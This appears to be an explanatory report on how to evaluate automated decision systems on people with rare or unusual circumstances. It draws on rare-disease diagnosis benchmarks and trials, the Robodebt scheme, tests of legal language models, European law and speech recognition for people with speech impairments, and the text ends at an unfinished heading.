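An agency needs to know how many people receive wrong decisions from the system and caseworkers combined. At the 95% threshold in the first table, the system answers 9,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. It refers the other 1,000 to caseworkers, including 150 that it would have got wrong. If caseworkers get 5% of the referred cases wrong, there are 100 errors in total, half as many as without referral. If they get 15% wrong, there are 200 errors, the same as without referral, and decisions take longer. The agency has to measure the caseworkers' error rate on referred cases, since these are probably harder than the ones they usually see.

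Caseworkers may also rely too much on the system. If they see its suggested answers and approve 100 of the 150 wrong ones, at least 150 errors remain in total. The agency can measure this effect by showing the suggestion for a random half of the referred cases and hiding it for the rest. *Unequal Uncertainty* studies a form of abstention in which the reviewer never sees the model's prediction for a referred case. But seeing a suggestion isn't always harmful. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes a study at several hospitals in which radiologists with AI help were right 97.6% of the time, compared with about 92% for two AI products alone.

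Average waiting times can hide long delays for a few people. If the system decides 90% of claims the same day and the rest wait 40 days for a caseworker, the average wait is four days. A carer whose circumstances nearly always trigger a referral will nearly always wait 40 days. The agency should report referral rates and waiting times by group. It also needs enough caseworkers to keep up with referrals. If they can handle 100,000 a year and 120,000 arrive, the backlog grows by 20,000 every year.

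The threshold needs regular checking too. *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation* points out that setting one requires examples of both successes and failures from actual use. Finding failures by hand is slow, especially when the system rarely fails, and new ones may be needed after the system is updated.

### Follow-up when outcomes are missing

Once a system is in use, an agency often learns whether a decision was right only if someone reviews the case, usually because the system referred it or the person affected contested the result. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem.

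Suppose the invented system refuses 20,000 claims without referring them, 1,000 of those claimants appeal, and 400 win. The agency could report an error rate of 2%, which assumes no other refusals were wrong, or 40%, which assumes the people who appealed are typical of everyone refused. Even if every appeal reached the right result, the appeals show only that the true rate is between 2% and 97%.

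The bias can also hide which people the system fails. Suppose it wrongly refuses 200 students and 200 carers. If one student in five appeals but only one carer in 50, the agency will learn of 40 errors affecting students and four affecting carers. Someone with unusual circumstances may not realise her refusal was wrong. People whom the system wrongly approves have no reason to appeal.

Hospitals have a similar problem if doctors take biopsies only from patients whose scans the system flags. Suppose 50 patients have cancer and the system flags 40 of them. If only one of the ten missed cancers is discovered later, the system will appear to have found 40 out of 41, or 98%, when it found 80%. Developers who retrain the system on these outcomes may record the other nine patients as healthy, which would train it to miss similar cancers.

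The agency can avoid much of this bias by having people review a random sample of the cases the system decided alone, without seeing its answers. At the 95% threshold, the invented system decides 900,000 cases a year. Reviewing 1% of them, or 9,000 cases, would find about 50 errors, which would put the error rate between roughly 0.4% and 0.7%. But if only ten of the 900,000 cases share an unusual circumstance, the sample has only about a 10% chance of including any of them.

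Reviewing half of the 1% of cases farthest from the training data would add about 4,500 reviews. The agency could then reweight the results, as in importance sampling. If the ten people are in that 1%, the sample will almost certainly include at least one of them. But if their forms look ordinary because no field records the deciding fact, the agency may not learn of the problem until one of the ten contests a decision or uses a legal right to human review.

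## Evidence from rare disease diagnosis

Few other fields give testers as many rare cases with trustworthy reference answers as rare disease diagnosis does. Patients with a rare disease often learn eventually whether a diagnosis was right, whereas a claimant with unusual circumstances may never learn whether a decision about her was. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts the average delay before diagnosis at four to eight years and reports that 70% to 80% of rare diseases have a genetic cause. A laboratory that finds the responsible mutation can usually settle the diagnosis, and doctors often publish the case. Each of the more than 10,000 known rare diseases has few patients, but together they have produced thousands of solved cases of conditions that most doctors have never seen.

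Roughly half of people with rare diseases remain undiagnosed after extensive testing and specialist review, according to OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026). Testers can't score a system on these patients because nobody knows the correct diagnosis.

Researchers have built several test sets from solved cases. Many describe each patient with terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary for symptoms and other findings. The *MIMIC-RD* test set (Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) draws on hospital notes instead of published reports.

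| Test set | Origin of the cases | Cases | Diseases | What the system sees | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RareBench | Several public collections | 1,122 to 2,185, depending on the study | 301 to 421 | Mostly symptom terms | Nguyen, Yang and colleagues |
| Phenopacket Store | Published case reports | 5,213 in the version from 2024 | 378 | Symptom terms | Reese and colleagues |
| RareArena | Published case reports | 12,938 held back for testing | 3,727 | Free text | Chen and colleagues |
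| MIMIC-RD | Hospital discharge summaries | 145 | 120 | Symptom terms extracted by software | Eiz AlDin and colleagues |

### One pooled score, very different tests

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues looked for every study that had measured top-1 recall, the share of cases in which a language model, or a system built on one, ranked the right rare disease first. They found 15 studies with 19 results, covering 39,529 cases. The pooled recall was 43.3%, but individual results ranged from 19.3% to 82.0%, a far wider spread than chance would produce. The pooled figure therefore doesn't predict how well a system would do in any particular hospital.

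Scores differed most between test sets, with a pooled score of 52.0% on RareBench and 21.7% on Phenopacket Store. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues link this gap to ultra-rare diseases, which affect fewer than one person in a million. Ultra-rare diseases make up about 53% of the diseases in Phenopacket Store and 29% of those in RareBench. On a Chinese list of diseases, of which only 1.7% were ultra-rare, one model scored 64.5%.

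Part of the gap comes from differences in the systems tested. Both pooled results for Phenopacket Store came from language models working alone, while two of the six for RareBench came from systems that could also consult outside knowledge or work through a case in several steps. The best models working alone scored 32% to 46% on RareBench and 20% to 24% on Phenopacket Store, a smaller but still large gap.

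Rarity doesn't explain all of the remaining difference in scores, either. The MAC Medline test set has almost the same share of ultra-rare diseases as RareBench, yet models working alone scored only 16% to 20% on it. MAC Medline has 302 cases of 301 diseases, while one of RareBench's main parts has 624 cases of just 74 diseases, so a model that reliably diagnoses one of those 74 gets credit for about eight cases on average. The MAC Medline reports also date from after 2022, probably too late to be in the models' training data.

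### Data leakage

That last difference matters because of *data leakage*, which happens when a model's training data contain the test cases or their answers. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues judged all 19 results to be at high risk of bias, and leakage was a concern for 18 of them. They gave the remaining result, MAC Medline, the same rating because it would be hard to reproduce.

A little leakage can raise a score considerably. Suppose a model has memorised 15% of the case reports in a test and diagnoses all of those correctly, but only 20% of the others. Its top-1 recall will be 32%, but its chance of diagnosing a new patient correctly is 20%. The cases in Phenopacket Store also come from published reports, but the low scores on it suggest that models have memorised few of them this well. Turning a report into a list of standard terms probably makes it harder to recognise.

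Leakage is difficult to avoid for the rarest diseases. If a disease has only one published case, a model that can identify the disease learned about it from that case report. Testing the model on the same report measures recall of that case, but the next patient will have somewhat different symptoms. Testers can avoid this by using private records or reports published after the model's training data ended.

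Evaluators can also hold back whole diseases from the training data. MINT, a small language model with extra training in rare disease diagnosis, had a top-1 recall of 47.6% on diseases in its training data and 7.0% on other diseases. A system that looked up information while answering scored 13.8% on those other diseases. *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025) found that models with this kind of extra training often did worse on patients from other sources, and suggests that they had memorised particular links between diseases and symptoms. Such a model is therefore likely to be much less accurate on diseases missing from its training data than its overall score implies.

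### Language models against Exomiser

In the best-known comparison with older software, Reese and colleagues gave the same 5,213 cases to seven language models and to Exomiser. Exomiser normally ranks a patient's genetic variants, but they used it only to compare each patient's list of symptoms with catalogued diseases. For the language models, a program turned each symptom list into a short description with the patient's sex, age and age at onset, and the findings that doctors had observed or ruled out.

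Only a genetic test can tell apart the three subtypes of geleophysic dysplasia, an inherited growth disorder, so an answer that names only the general disease should count as right. Reese and colleagues' scoring software used Mondo, a catalogue that arranges diseases in a hierarchy. The software accepted an answer that matched the recorded diagnosis, was listed as equivalent to it, or was a slightly broader category containing it, so "geleophysic dysplasia" counted as right for a patient with geleophysic dysplasia 2. The same rule applied to Exomiser. The software found a match in Mondo for 94% of the models' suggestions, so it may occasionally have marked a correct answer wrong because of unusual wording.

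| | Right disease ranked first | In the top 3 | In the top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exomiser | 35.5% | 46.3% | 58.5% |
| Best language model (o1-preview) | 23.6% | 31.2% | 36.8% |

Exomiser also performed best for patients with few recorded findings, for those with many, and in each of three disease groups. The best medical language model scored 19%, lower than every general-purpose model tested.

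The language models are now old: o1-preview dates from September 2024. The test also suited Exomiser, because experts had already converted each case into the kind of terms it needs. Several of the paper's authors had helped develop Exomiser, though the automatic scoring left them little room to favour it. Exomiser may also have its own leakage problem, because its disease profiles come from published reports, possibly including some of those used in the test.

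The scoring method also affects the size of the gap. In *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), Exomiser scored 27.0% on the same 5,213 cases, 8.5 points lower than in the earlier test, where it led the best language model by 11.9 points. Scores from different papers are therefore a poor guide to which system is better, even when the cases are the same.

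### Newer systems on the same kind of case

The clearest progress has come from letting models look up medical information. Yang and colleagues trained a model called RareSeek-R1 and tested it with and without a database that links genes, symptoms and diseases. *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases* (Nguyen, Gray and colleagues, 2026) describes liteOdyssey, in which a general-purpose model follows a written diagnostic procedure and searches public medical databases. The team developed the procedure on 50 cases. After each round, a second model proposed changes, and a clinician decided which to accept. The table gives top-1 recall on cases from Phenopacket Store when the models were given symptoms but no genetic data.

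| System | Cases | Top-1 recall | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview alone | 5,213 | 23.6% | Reese and colleagues |
| RareSeek-R1 alone | 5,213 | 21.0% | Yang and colleagues |
| RareSeek-R1 with the database | 5,213 | 41.4% | Yang and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 873 | 22.9% | Nguyen, Gray and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 in liteOdyssey | 873 | 59.6% | Nguyen, Gray and colleagues |

GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, scored about the same working alone as o1-preview. This doesn't prove that unaided models have stopped improving, because the two samples differ and there are already newer models than GPT-5.4. Comparing each system with and without outside information is more reliable, and the outside information added 20 points in one system and 37 in the other.

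Earlier work helps explain why looking things up matters so much. In *A systematic assessment of large language models’ knowledge of rare diseases*, Groza, Marcello and colleagues (2025) asked six models, now old, for the main symptoms of 10,892 diseases. They scored each answer against an expert-made list by dividing the number of symptoms the two lists shared by the number that appeared on at least one of them. The median score was below 0.10 for every model. For two lists of 20 symptoms, a score that low means they share fewer than four.

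Access to databases accounted for only part of liteOdyssey's gain. Nguyen, Gray and colleagues looked separately at 150 cases of diseases they could not link to an entry in Orphanet, often because the disease was newly described or poorly indexed. Under a strict scoring rule, GPT-5.4 alone ranked the right disease first in 6.0% of these cases. A better prompt did not help (4.7%), access to the databases raised the score to 30.7%, and the full procedure raised it to 60.7%. One step in the procedure is to search for recently described diseases when part of the patient's condition remains unexplained.

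Searching can also cause a kind of leakage. Phenopacket Store consists of published cases, and liteOdyssey can search PubMed, an index of medical papers, so it might find the report that a test case came from. Its gain was much smaller on private records. Among 515 patients of the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a version adapted to such patients raised top-1 recall from 16.7% to 20.4%. Physicians who didn't know which system had produced each answer confirmed a modest improvement. These patients are harder to diagnose, which could explain the smaller gain even if there was no leakage.

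The most prominent system of this type is DeepRare, a group of cooperating language-model programs with more than 40 specialised tools, described in *An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning* (*Nature*, 2026). It ranked the correct diagnosis first in about 57% of cases, averaged across several public test sets. A 2025 preprint of the paper reports that DeepRare beat the next best method by 24 points, and that it scored 70.6% against Exomiser's 53.2% for 109 patients with genetic data.

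According to *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), DeepRare covers 3,134 diseases, fewer than a third of those known. Ten specialists checked its references in 180 cases and gave them an average accuracy score of 95.4%. Accurate references help a doctor check a suggestion, but they don't guarantee that the diagnosis is right. On 370 cases from one part of RareBench, DeepRare scored 52% to 56% when it could search 67,795 solved cases and 39.5% when it could not. On the same 370 cases, liteOdyssey scored 58.6%.

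### Training on synthetic cases

To make up for the shortage of real patients, Chen and colleagues trained their model, RaDaR, on 104,666 synthetic cases as well as 49,170 published ones. They simulated each synthetic patient's symptoms from Orphanet's records, much as Alsentzer and colleagues did, but started with up to three of the disease's common symptoms.

A language model then wrote up the case in two rounds. In the first, it received the symptoms without the name of the disease, so it could not simply write a textbook description. In the second, it received the name and corrected anything implausible.

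Chen and colleagues tested the effect of synthetic training cases on a smaller version of RaDaR. The model reached 39.1% accuracy when trained on synthetic cases alone, compared with 37.6% on real cases alone. Adding synthetic cases to real ones raised accuracy most, by 7.3 points, for diseases that had no real training cases. Real cases covered only 3.5% of the ultra-rare diseases, and adding synthetic cases raised this to 32.8%.

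Synthetic training cases do little for patients whose diseases have no recorded symptoms. RaDaR's training data still lacked nearly 2,000 rare diseases because this information was missing. Groza and colleagues found that Orphanet listed symptoms for only 4,281 of its 10,892 diseases, although other catalogues fill some of the gaps.

On the 5,213 cases that Reese and colleagues used, RaDaR's top-5 recall was 48.2%, which isn't comparable with the top-1 scores in the table. RaDaR clearly did better than o1-preview, which included the right disease in its first ten suggestions only 36.8% of the time. Exomiser's top-5 recall in the earlier test must have been between its top-3 score of 46.3% and its top-10 score of 58.5%, so RaDaR did about as well or somewhat worse. Chen and colleagues report that RaDaR beat Exomiser in their own comparison, another sign of how much scores depend on the way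 testers run and grade the systems.

### From case reports to hospital notes

People who write case reports already know the diagnosis and tend to leave out unrelated findings. Hospital notes include the patient's other illnesses, side effects of treatment and passing complaints. Eiz AlDin and colleagues took 1,000 patients from a public collection of American hospital records, used language models to find mentions of rare diseases, and had four medical students check them. They kept the 145 patients who had a rare disease according to at least three of the students. Software extracted an average of 128 findings per patient, compared with 16 per case in the set used by Reese and colleagues.

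The best of five models ranked a patient's rare disease first 19% of the time and in its top ten 35% of the time. All five were freely downloadable and are now old. The task may also have been partly unfair, because someone with a known rare disease can go into hospital for an unrelated reason, such as a broken hip, and most of the findings in her notes will then be unrelated to that disease.

Exomiser performs even worse on findings that software extracts from notes. Yang and colleagues tested it on 4,306 hospital records and found a top-1 recall of 5.7%, far below its scores on expert-prepared cases. RareSeek-R1 scored 68.4% when given the full notes and 19.2% when given only the extracted terms.

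RaDaR shows the same pattern. The table gives top-5 recall at three Chinese hospitals. DeepRare's scores are calculated from the differences Chen and colleagues report.

| Hospital | Patients | RaDaR with full notes | RaDaR with symptom terms only | DeepRare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peking Union | 211 | 66.9% | 35.1% | 32.2% |
| Xuanwu | 35 | 72.6% | 28.6% | 37.1% |
| Xijing | 27 | 84.1% | 55.6% | 63.0% |

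RaDaR did far better than DeepRare with full notes. With only symptom terms, it did slightly better at one hospital and worse at the other two. RaDaR's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from reading the notes and much less from better diagnostic reasoning. Chen and colleagues could not run DeepRare in full, because one of its tools was offline and only part of its collection of solved cases was public.

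RareSeek-R1's low score on RareBench in the meta-analysis also probably has more to do with the lack of full notes than with unfamiliar patients. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues point out that the model scored 68.4% on records from the institutions that supplied its training data but only 39.2% on RareBench. When Yang and colleagues tested it on 283 full records from other hospitals, however, it scored 71.9%.

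Full notes can make a test too easy, however. They may record a genetic finding, a specialist's opinion or a response to treatment that nearly reveals the diagnosis. Chen and colleagues cut each record off just before it first named the disease, but the remaining text may still mention a test that a doctor ordered because she suspected the disease, and such notes don't exist yet at a patient's first appointment.

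*Initial-Visit Specialty Triage in Rare Diseases Using Large Language Models* (Shen, 2026) tested how well models make an earlier decision, the choice of specialist for a first visit. The models saw only information that would be available at that point and chose from 30 specialties. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, choosing an acceptable specialty 71% of the time. On 78 published cases, 14 models averaged 60%, three nurses 49% and three computer science graduates 46%. The nurses had little experience of rare diseases, so the study doesn't show how the models compare with doctors who make such referrals.

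### Doctors working with a model

Chen and colleagues also tested whether RaDaR could have suggested a diagnosis sooner than the doctors did. Using the records of 113 patients, they ran it on what doctors knew at each visit. RaDaR listed the right disease before the doctors first suspected it in 61% of cases, at the same visit in 26%, and not at all in 13%. The average gain was 1.9 months. That is small compared with the average of 46 months between first symptoms and suspicion, but 40 of those months had passed before the patients reached the hospitals in the study. A correct suggestion saves time only if a doctor acts on it, and the study could not test this because the doctors never saw RaDaR's lists.

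In a randomised trial, Chen and colleagues tested whether RaDaR helps physicians diagnose rare diseases. They recruited 84 physicians from 28 hospitals, of whom 76 finished. Each physician first diagnosed five cases unaided, then tried again with either internet search alone or internet search and RaDaR. The first attempts were right 11.5% of the time in the search group and 13.3% in the RaDaR group. On the second attempt, accuracy rose to 28.0% with search alone and 49.4% with search and RaDaR. Both groups took about the same time per case.

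The physicians also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The search group gave 27.1% of its wrong answers a rating of 4 or 5, compared with 65.9% in the RaDaR group. In 100 cases, the search group would give about 72 wrong answers, 20 of them with high confidence, while the RaDaR group would give about 51, 33 of them with high confidence. A doctor who is confident in a wrong diagnosis may stop looking for the right one, so some patients could be worse off with RaDaR even though more patients overall get a correct diagnosis.

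The search group was not allowed to use any language model, so the trial doesn't show whether RaDaR is better than the chatbots that many doctors can already use. The trial also included only confirmed cases of rare disease. In an ordinary clinic, most patients have common conditions, and a list of rare diseases could lead to needless tests. Measuring that risk would take a trial that includes such patients.

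### Unsolved cases at Boston Children's Hospital

All of these tests use patients whose diagnosis was already known. Researchers from Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard University and OpenAI instead tested o3 Deep Research, an older model that can search the scientific literature, on 376 cases that specialists had analysed without finding an answer. OpenAI describes the study, which appeared in *NEJM AI* in June 2026. For each case, the model received the patient's symptoms and a table of genetic variants, usually with data from both parents, and had to propose the most plausible genetic cause and explain the evidence.

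A proposal counted as a diagnosis only if at least two members of the team reviewed it and experts classified the variant as disease-causing, or probably so, under the rules that clinical laboratories use. A certified laboratory then had to confirm the variant, and the clinical team had to report the result to the family. Eighteen cases (4.8%) met all of these requirements.

| Group | Cases | Diagnoses | Share |
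|---|---|---|---|
| Neurodevelopmental conditions | 100 | 10 | 10.0% |
| Neuromuscular disease | 61 | 4 | 6.6% |
| Sudden unexpected death in childhood | 200 | 2 | 1.0% |
| Early psychosis | 15 | 2 | 13.3% |

The shares differ partly because some of these conditions are more likely than others to have a single genetic cause. The figure for early psychosis is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 40%. One of the neuromuscular patients first showed muscle weakness at age nine and learned the cause shortly before her 28th birthday.

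Seven of the 18 diagnoses had already been made outside the research team but were missing from the record the team reviewed. These seven serve as a small blind test, because neither the model nor the team had access to the earlier, independent diagnoses. The other 11 were new and make up 2.9% of all the cases.

Confirming each case individually provides evidence that a benchmark can't. Nobody had recorded the 11 new diagnoses before, so the model could not have memorized them from its training data. A laboratory also found the variant in the patient, so the result doesn't depend on a grader's opinion of whether two disease names are close enough. In one case, the model inferred that a piece of chromosome 22 was missing, although the table it received did not list this. It linked a run of poor-quality readings there to the patient's heart, immune and psychiatric problems, and further sequencing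 confirmed the deletion. A single case like this shows that a system can help someone whose circumstances don't appear in any test set.

The study doesn't show how often the system would help such a person. The team could confirm only what the model proposed, so the other 358 cases may include diagnoses it missed, as well as patients with no single genetic cause. On two sets of solved cases, the model found the right answer in both of two runs for 48 of 51 patients and 45 of 57. But the team had used solved cases to refine the model's instructions, and the causes of solved cases were presumably easier to find. The study also had no comparison group in which experts reviewed the same cases again without the model. OpenAI notes that other reanalyses of heavily reviewed cases also solved less than 10% of them.

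The researchers did not measure how much work the wrong proposals caused. If the model made one proposal for every case, experts reviewed about 21 proposals for each confirmed diagnosis, and if it made three, they reviewed about 63. The model's confidence scores could reduce this work, since they averaged 86 out of 100 for consistently correct answers on solved cases and 42 for the rest. But the experts could see these scores and may have looked harder at proposals with high ones, which would have made them more likely to miss a correct diagnosis with a low score.

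## Evidence from law, public benefits and disabled users

People who lose a benefit rarely get a controlled test of whether the decision was right. Some of the clearest evidence on benefits decisions comes from a public inquiry into one very large failure in Australia.

### Robodebt

Australians on benefits had to report their income every fortnight. From July 2015 to November 2019, the government compared those reports with tax office data to find people it might have overpaid, as Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare* describes. The scheme, which became known as Robodebt, used a simple written rule. When it had no better information, it divided a person's yearly income evenly among the fortnights and recalculated their benefits.

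Suppose a benefit pays A$600 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$150. (These figures are invented.) A woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year and then loses her job. She claims the benefit for the second half, when she earns nothing.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Income after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
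| Benefit she received | None | A$600 |
| Benefit due on her actual income | None | A$600 |
| Benefit due on her averaged income | Not claimed | A$175 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | A$425 |

The averaging rule says she owes 13 × A$425, or A$5,525, when she owes nothing.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone with the same income every fortnight. It can also err in a claimant's favour. For example, a claimant might earn nothing in half of her fortnights and A$300 in the rest. She should get A$600 when she earns nothing and A$525 when she earns A$300, but averaging gives her A$600 every fortnight. The scheme existed to recover money, so only errors against claimants led to demands for payment.

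Peter Whiteford, who studied robodebt's income averaging for the inquiry, writes in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that the method assumed stable earnings throughout the year. This is unlikely for people who don't work standard full-time hours, particularly students, whose academic year doesn't match the tax year. Such people are not rare among benefit claimants. The method failed because a yearly total doesn't show when someone earned the money, so two people with the same total look identical even if only one of them was overpaid.

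The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, found that the scheme's use of averaging did not produce accurate results. Albanese's government statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quotes the Commission's conclusion that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal". According to Schneider's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the report describes the scheme as known from the start to be inconsistent with social security law.

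ifa's *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme 'cruel and crude'* reports that the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. These totals don't give an error rate, because some of those people may have been overpaid, even though income averaging was not a lawful way to establish it.

A tester could have found the fault with one worked example like the one above. A large test set would not have revealed it if officials had produced the reference answers by averaging, because the program would have scored 100%. But better testing would not necessarily have stopped the scheme. In the preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), commissioner Catherine Holmes calls averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology" and remarks on how little interest there seems to have been in whether the scheme was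 legal.

### Language models and obscure law

Tests of language models on case law show the effect of rarity more directly. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) tested several models, all now old, on randomly chosen US federal cases. The questions had checkable answers, such as who wrote the court's opinion. Even the best model, GPT-4, gave false information at least 58% of the time. The models made more errors on cases from the lowest federal courts than on Supreme Court cases, and more on cases that later rulings seldom cite. Among Supreme Court cases, they did worst on the oldest and newest.

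Looking things up helps AI systems in law, as it does in medicine, but it doesn't eliminate false answers. Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested commercial legal research tools that search a collection of legal documents before answering (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2025). The tools still gave false information in 17% to 33% of their answers.

Both studies mainly test whether a model can report the law correctly, but a benefits claimant also needs the model to apply a rule to her own facts. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) gave models all the information needed to complete 51 simplified US tax returns. The best models of mid-2025 got fewer than a third of the returns right. They misused tax tables, made arithmetic mistakes and misjudged eligibility for credits. Newer models would probably do much better, but a test this small can't establish that a model is reliable. A model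 that got all 51 right could still be wrong on nearly 6% of similar returns, by the exact version of the rule of three.

The 2026 tests on Chinese criminal law described earlier are more relevant to unusual claimants, because they checked whether a model's answer changed when a decisive fact changed. But none of these tests measures how often a model gives wrong advice to real people with unusual combinations of circumstances.

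### The right to be an exception

If an agency can't measure how often a system is wrong about people like a particular claimant, it still has to decide whether to act on the system's output. Cen and Raghavan argue that she has a right to be an exception to a data-driven rule. The agency may not presume that the rule suits her just because it is accurate on average. Before harming her, it must take care to rule out the possibility that she is an exception, and the greater the possible harm, the more care it must take. This depends on three considerations:

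- **Individualisation** is how much of the relevant information about her the rule takes into account. A judge can consider a new fact, such as a defendant's dependants, but most trained models accept only a fixed set of inputs. Adding inputs also brings back the reference class problem, because it leaves fewer similar past cases.
- **Uncertainty** remains even if the rule uses every relevant fact. More information can reduce uncertainty that comes from ignorance, but some events are unpredictable at the time of the decision. A college can't know whom an applicant will befriend or whether she will take a part-time job.
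- **Harm** determines how much certainty the agency needs. Cen and Raghavan give the extreme example of confining a newborn for life on a prediction that the child will commit murder. No rule that used only facts available at birth could be certain enough to justify this.

A simple calculation shows how harm and uncertainty interact. Let p be the probability that a claimant is ineligible, H the harm of wrongly refusing her and K the cost of wrongly paying her. Refusing her has the lower expected cost when

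(1 − p) × H < p × K

which means p > H / (H + K)

If a wrongful refusal does 19 times as much harm as a wrongful payment, the agency should refuse an applicant only when it is more than 95% sure that she is ineligible.

An agency can violate this right even when its decision is correct. A court that sentenced people by coin toss would sometimes reach the right result, but the method would still be unsuitable. This matters when nobody can observe what would have happened under a different decision. A defendant denied bail can't prove that he would have appeared in court, but he can ask whether the court had good enough grounds to predict that he wouldn't.

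Individual review costs money and may make decisions worse. Caseworkers get tired, disagree with one another and may be less accurate than the system, as radiologists were on average in the chest X-ray study. An agency that spends its budget on reviews may also keep other claimants waiting.

Cen and Raghavan reply that the right doesn't require agencies to abandon rules or to treat everyone who dislikes a decision as an exception. A low-risk decision may need only a brief check. They also suggest a procedure for challenges, modelled on US employment discrimination law. The claimant first shows that the agency did not properly consider harm, individualisation or uncertainty. The agency can answer that a different decision would have required significant resources or done disproportionate harm to others. The claimant can then win by proposing a better procedure that avoids those problems.

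Lawmakers in the United States introduced mandatory sentences to make outcomes more consistent and predictable, but the rules shifted power to prosecutors, who could choose charges to obtain guilty pleas. When murder carried an automatic death sentence, many juries refused to convict. The Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences in 1976.

Cen and Raghavan also argue that human mistakes are more varied than a program's. If ten employers use the same program and it wrongly rejects an applicant, she loses all ten jobs. If ten people judged her independently and each had a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting her, the chance that all ten would do so would be about six in a million. Individual review could therefore help her even if reviewers made more mistakes overall. This argument is weaker for benefits, because a claimant usually has only one agency to apply to.

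Their reply addresses cost better than accuracy. The calculation above needs a probability for this particular claimant, and without further assumptions, no statistical method can guarantee one for someone unlike anyone in the data. The right may therefore amount to a duty to refer unusual cases to reviewers when the possible harm is high, which helps only if the reviewers judge those cases better than the system does.

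### European law

Since May 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has given people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, made with explicit consent, or authorised by EU or national law.

Under Article 22's contract and consent exceptions, a person can demand human intervention, give her own view and contest the decision. Automated benefits decisions probably rely on the exception for decisions authorised by law. The authorising law must include suitable safeguards, but Article 22 doesn't list them. Article 22 doesn't apply if a caseworker genuinely makes the decision. But in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

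The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the change would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early compromise draft among member states dropped the change. The member states agreed on their negotiating position for the wider package on 21 October 2026. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. The current Article 22 applies until the EU adopts a new law.

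The EU's AI Act classes many systems that assess eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk. Developers must test high-risk systems against measures and thresholds chosen in advance, using data that sufficiently represents the people the system will be used on. Where appropriate, the instructions must report performance for specific groups, and a person must be able to override the system.

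These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, and they now start on the following dates.

| Type of system | Date |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, including public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems covered by the product laws in Annex I, such as many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems for public authorities that were already in use when the rules started | 2 August 2030, or earlier if their design changes significantly |

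The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk systems. This right takes effect on the Act's general start date, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives as 2 August 2026. But it may have little effect before December 2027, because the rules that define high-risk systems don't apply until then.

Testing a system on disabled people often requires health data, which has extra protection under the GDPR. The AI Act originally let only developers of high-risk systems use such data, in exceptional cases, to detect and correct bias. The 2026 amendments extend this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to developers and users of other AI systems. An agency could therefore check its own results for disabled claimants where strictly necessary and if it follows the Act's safeguards.

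Neither law sets a maximum error rate for people with rare circumstances. A test set can be representative and still contain nobody like a particular claimant. The AI Act might not cover a program like Robodebt, because its definition of AI is meant to exclude software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. Article 22 has no such limit, so it would apply to a similar program in Europe if no person was genuinely involved in the decision.

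### Speech recognition for people with speech impairments

Disabled people can also have trouble using a system before it makes any decision about them. Speech recognition is one of the few areas in which researchers have measured this. The usual score is the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words spoken

In *Automatic Speech Recognition of Disordered Speech*, Green, MacDonald and colleagues (2021) studied 432 people who described their speech as impaired. Each person recorded at least 300 short phrases through a website. Models trained on typical speech had a median word error rate of 31%, compared with 4.6% for models adapted to each speaker's recordings. The adapted models were generally more accurate than human transcribers.

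More recent models do well without a separate version for each speaker. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used more than 400 hours of recordings from over 500 people with various speech disabilities. The winning entry had a word error rate of 8.1%, which isn't directly comparable with the earlier 31% because the speakers and material were different.

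If everyone says the same number of words, error rates of 5% for 95 speakers and 67% for the other five also average 8.1%, but those five could not rely on the system to make a phone call. The way researchers gather recordings may also leave out the people who would have the most trouble, because someone who can't use a website, read a prompt aloud or speak for long enough to record hundreds of phrases is less likely to take part.

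Speech has a great advantage for testing because a single person can supply hundreds of test cases. If a woman has a speech pattern that no one else shares, a tester can set aside some of her recordings and measure the error rate for her alone. This largely avoids the reference class problem, although her speech may change with tiredness or illness. An agency can't do the same for a benefits decision, because she may make only one claim.

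### Outliers who differ from one another

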